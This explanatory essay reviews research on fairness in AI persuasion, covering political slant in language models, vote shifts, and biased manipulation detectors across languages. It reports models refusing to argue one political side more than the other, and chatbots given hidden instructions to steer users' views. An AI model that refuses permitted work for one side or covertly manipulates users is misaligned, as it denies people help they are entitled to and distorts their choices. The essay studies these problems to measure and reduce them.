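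The evidence is thinnest for people in distress. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after talking to a chatbot that allegedly encouraged him. A single case can't show how common such harm is, and researchers couldn't ethically assign people in crisis to a manipulative chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues did not cover mental health, companionship or romance. Before harmless experiments, researchers could at least ask participants about loneliness, debt or low mood, then check whether the answers predict how much they are persuaded.

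### When equal effects do unequal harm

Even a precise estimate of how much AI persuades each group would not be enough to judge whether the persuasion was fair. Suppose a chatbot sells a herbal sleeping tablet that is dangerous for anyone taking a certain blood-pressure drug. The chatbot raises the share of people who buy the tablet by ten percentage points in both age groups.

| | Under 40 | Over 70 |
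|---|---|---|
| People who talk to the chatbot | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra buyers | 100 | 100 |
| Share of extra buyers who take the drug | 2% | 40% |
| Extra people in danger | 2 | 40 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in both groups but endangers 20 times as many people in the older group. To equalise the danger through persuasion alone, the company would have to cut the effect on older people to half a percentage point. The chatbot can't influence both groups equally and harm them equally here, because the groups start with different risks. The company would do better to have the chatbot ask everyone about their medicines first.

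When a message is beneficial, the people a system fails to persuade lose out. If a vaccination chatbot answers worries well in English but badly in Bengali, Bengali speakers miss the benefit. The chatbot would still do well on a test that looked only for groups who were too easily persuaded.

### Does a model argue equally well for both sides?

Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential election, Potter and colleagues asked 18 language models about the effects of his and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics.

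| Question | Refusals, Biden | Refusals, Trump | Average length, Biden | Average length, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% | 170 words | 147 words |
| Negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% | 144 words | 165 words |

The models were twice as likely to refuse to make the case against Biden as the case against his opponent. In a simulated election, 16 of the 18 models chose Biden in all 100 attempts.

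Post-training seems to produce much of this slant. Mixtral chose Biden 47 times out of 100 before post-training and 100 times after. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in survey answers. Three model families were mostly near the political centre before post-training and close to strong Democrats after it.

How politically slanted a model looks also depends on who it is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on the same scales as American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. The models looked very liberal compared with most voters but quite moderate compared with the justices.

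Slants in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. When the researchers asked five newer models 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users, Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest overall lean, with 20% of its answers liberal and 13% conservative. But only 66% of its answers were neutral, compared with about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grok tended to lean conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice, so a user who asked it only one question could easily get a slanted answer.

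Another approach is to give a model paired requests, such as one for the case in favour of a policy and one for the case against, and have a judge model decide whether it treated them alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports these results:

| Model | Even-handed | Refuses | Adds opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
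| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

The paper's training method raised one model's score from 82% to 98% and eliminated its refusals, so developers can reduce this kind of slant.

### Does a political slant change votes?

Potter and colleagues had 695 registered American voters discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with one of three models over five exchanges. The models were not told to persuade. A control group of 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after these tasks.

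Among people who talked to a model, Biden's lead in voters grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This exaggerates the shift in support, because anyone who moved from 50 points to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. Average support for Biden rose only from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the models added between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

The experiment can't show that the slant was responsible, since nobody talked to a neutral model or one that favoured Trump. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three, moved undecided people the most and Trump supporters the least. Trump supporters whose views stayed the same or became firmer had a lower opinion of AI afterwards. So a slanted chatbot may serve one side worse by putting its supporters off a tool they would otherwise find useful.

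Aldahoul and colleagues ran a better test, because they compared models that lean in opposite directions. They used the survey answers to pick the most conservative and most liberal models on each of four subjects, including gun control and taxes. The 1,523 American participants discussed specific proposals with the models in three-minute conversations, then said whether they supported the proposals. When the models talked naturally, the direction of their lean made no detectable difference to participants' support. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and it was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered meaningful. Instructing the models to argue for one side increased the effect by 10.6 points, and both liberal and conservative instructions worked.

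Deliberate instructions therefore look more worrying than an accidental slant. But only half of the natural conversations ended on the side the model was supposed to favour, so the slant may hardly have come up. It would have many more chances to appear in a chatbot that someone consults for years.

The study also tested whether some people were easier to persuade. Trust in AI, familiarity with it, interest in politics and breadth of news reading made no detectable difference. People were persuaded less when the model's arguments went against their own party, but this result contradicted both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, so it needs to be replicated.

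### Is it biased to refuse one side?

A refusal is biased if the model would do the same job for the other side. One way to check is to swap the names in a request and see whether the answer changes. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does something similar with countries in international conflicts, and counts refusing a task for only one of the two countries as unequal treatment. For two Qwen3.5 models, the measured bias fell substantially when the researchers left out refusals and cases where a model rejected the premise.

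GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions of a request, and refused one but not the other in only 3.8% of pairs. This consistency may still favour established parties, which have staff to write their arguments, over new parties that may have been relying on the chatbot.

Swapping the names of the two sides doesn't work as a fairness test when the facts differ. A model that argues that vaccines do not cause autism, and refuses to argue that they do, treats the sides unequally because the evidence is unequal. To argue both sides with equal force, it would have to make more false claims for one of them, and accuracy should take priority over equal treatment. A developer can still apply the same rule to everyone, such as a ban on invented facts, and accept that it will hinder one side more. But on a question such as whether taxes should rise, people disagree mainly about values, so a model that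 argues for one side and refuses to argue for the other is biased, whatever the developer intended.

A model can also favour a side by adding caveats to only one side's argument. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measures both this hedging and refusals, and finds that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) finds that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in. People in each country could become more certain that their own country is right, and a test in English alone would not reveal this.

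### Judges that make unequal mistakes

Developers often use AI judges to check for slant and manipulation, so errors in the judges can create or hide unfairness. Potter and colleagues noticed that the program they used to detect refusals was more likely to classify answers about Trump as refusals. They replaced the candidates' names with "A" and "B" before running it so that its bias wouldn't distort their measurement of the models' bias.

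Bozdag and colleagues report that persuasion research has concentrated on English because English has the most data, and that researchers have not fully extended even basic detection to other languages. A monitor trained on few examples in a language may miss a threat or mistake an ordinary idiom for one. Speakers of that language then get less protection from manipulation, or the system blocks their honest arguments.

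Akbulut and colleagues used one judge for conversations in all three countries. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% on a set of difficult ones, but they don't report error rates by country. On a small sample of difficult cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and with ordinary people no more than chance. If people can't agree on what counts as manipulation, the choice of whose labels to use also affects whose way of arguing is judged manipulative.

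Equal error rates would not make a judge fair in every sense. Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones in both English and Hindi. It checks 1,000 messages in each language, and manipulation is rarer in the Hindi messages.

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages | 200 | 20 |
| Manipulative messages flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Honest messages flagged | 80 | 98 |
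| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 14% |

A Hindi speaker whose message the detector flags is far more likely to be innocent. To make the flags equally trustworthy, the developer would have to give the detector different error rates in the two languages. When manipulation is more common in one language, no imperfect detector can have both equal error rates and equally trustworthy flags, so the developer has to choose. Missed manipulation may be the greater concern if the system only alerts a human reviewer, while the reliability of the flags probably matters more if it deletes messages automatically.

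Even to calculate these figures, a developer needs honest and manipulative messages in each language, labelled by people who know it well.

### Who gets to use the best persuaders?

If only one side in a contest has a highly persuasive system, that side may beat a rival with a better case. Open models make this less likely. In the 2025 *Science* study, a small Llama model was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, and a local charity could run a model of that size cheaply.

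The training data is harder to get. The small Llama relied on a reward model trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which few charities could afford to collect. UK AISI does not release most transcripts from the comparison with expert humans because they contain personal data and others could use them to train persuasive models. Withholding them is sensible for safety, but it also preserves the advantage of organisations that can pay for their own experiments.

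The companies that run the main chatbots also have an audience already, which a free model does not. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. How much influence this gives them is unclear. Hidden instructions to argue for one side had a large effect in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, where the conversations were about a specific proposal, but hardly any in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, where the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up. Neither experiment tested the effect of a company refusing to help one side write its arguments.

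Company rules meant to close the gap can also widen it. OpenAI restricts the use of its models for political campaigning, so a small campaign that follows the rules loses a cheap source of help, while a dishonest group can download an open model and ignore them. The audience might not punish the dishonest group either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

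Republicans spent much more than Democrats on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms but gained no obvious advantage. Little public data exists on which campaigns use conversational AI, what they pay for it, or how often companies turn them away. The companies could publish how many campaign requests they refuse, by party and language.
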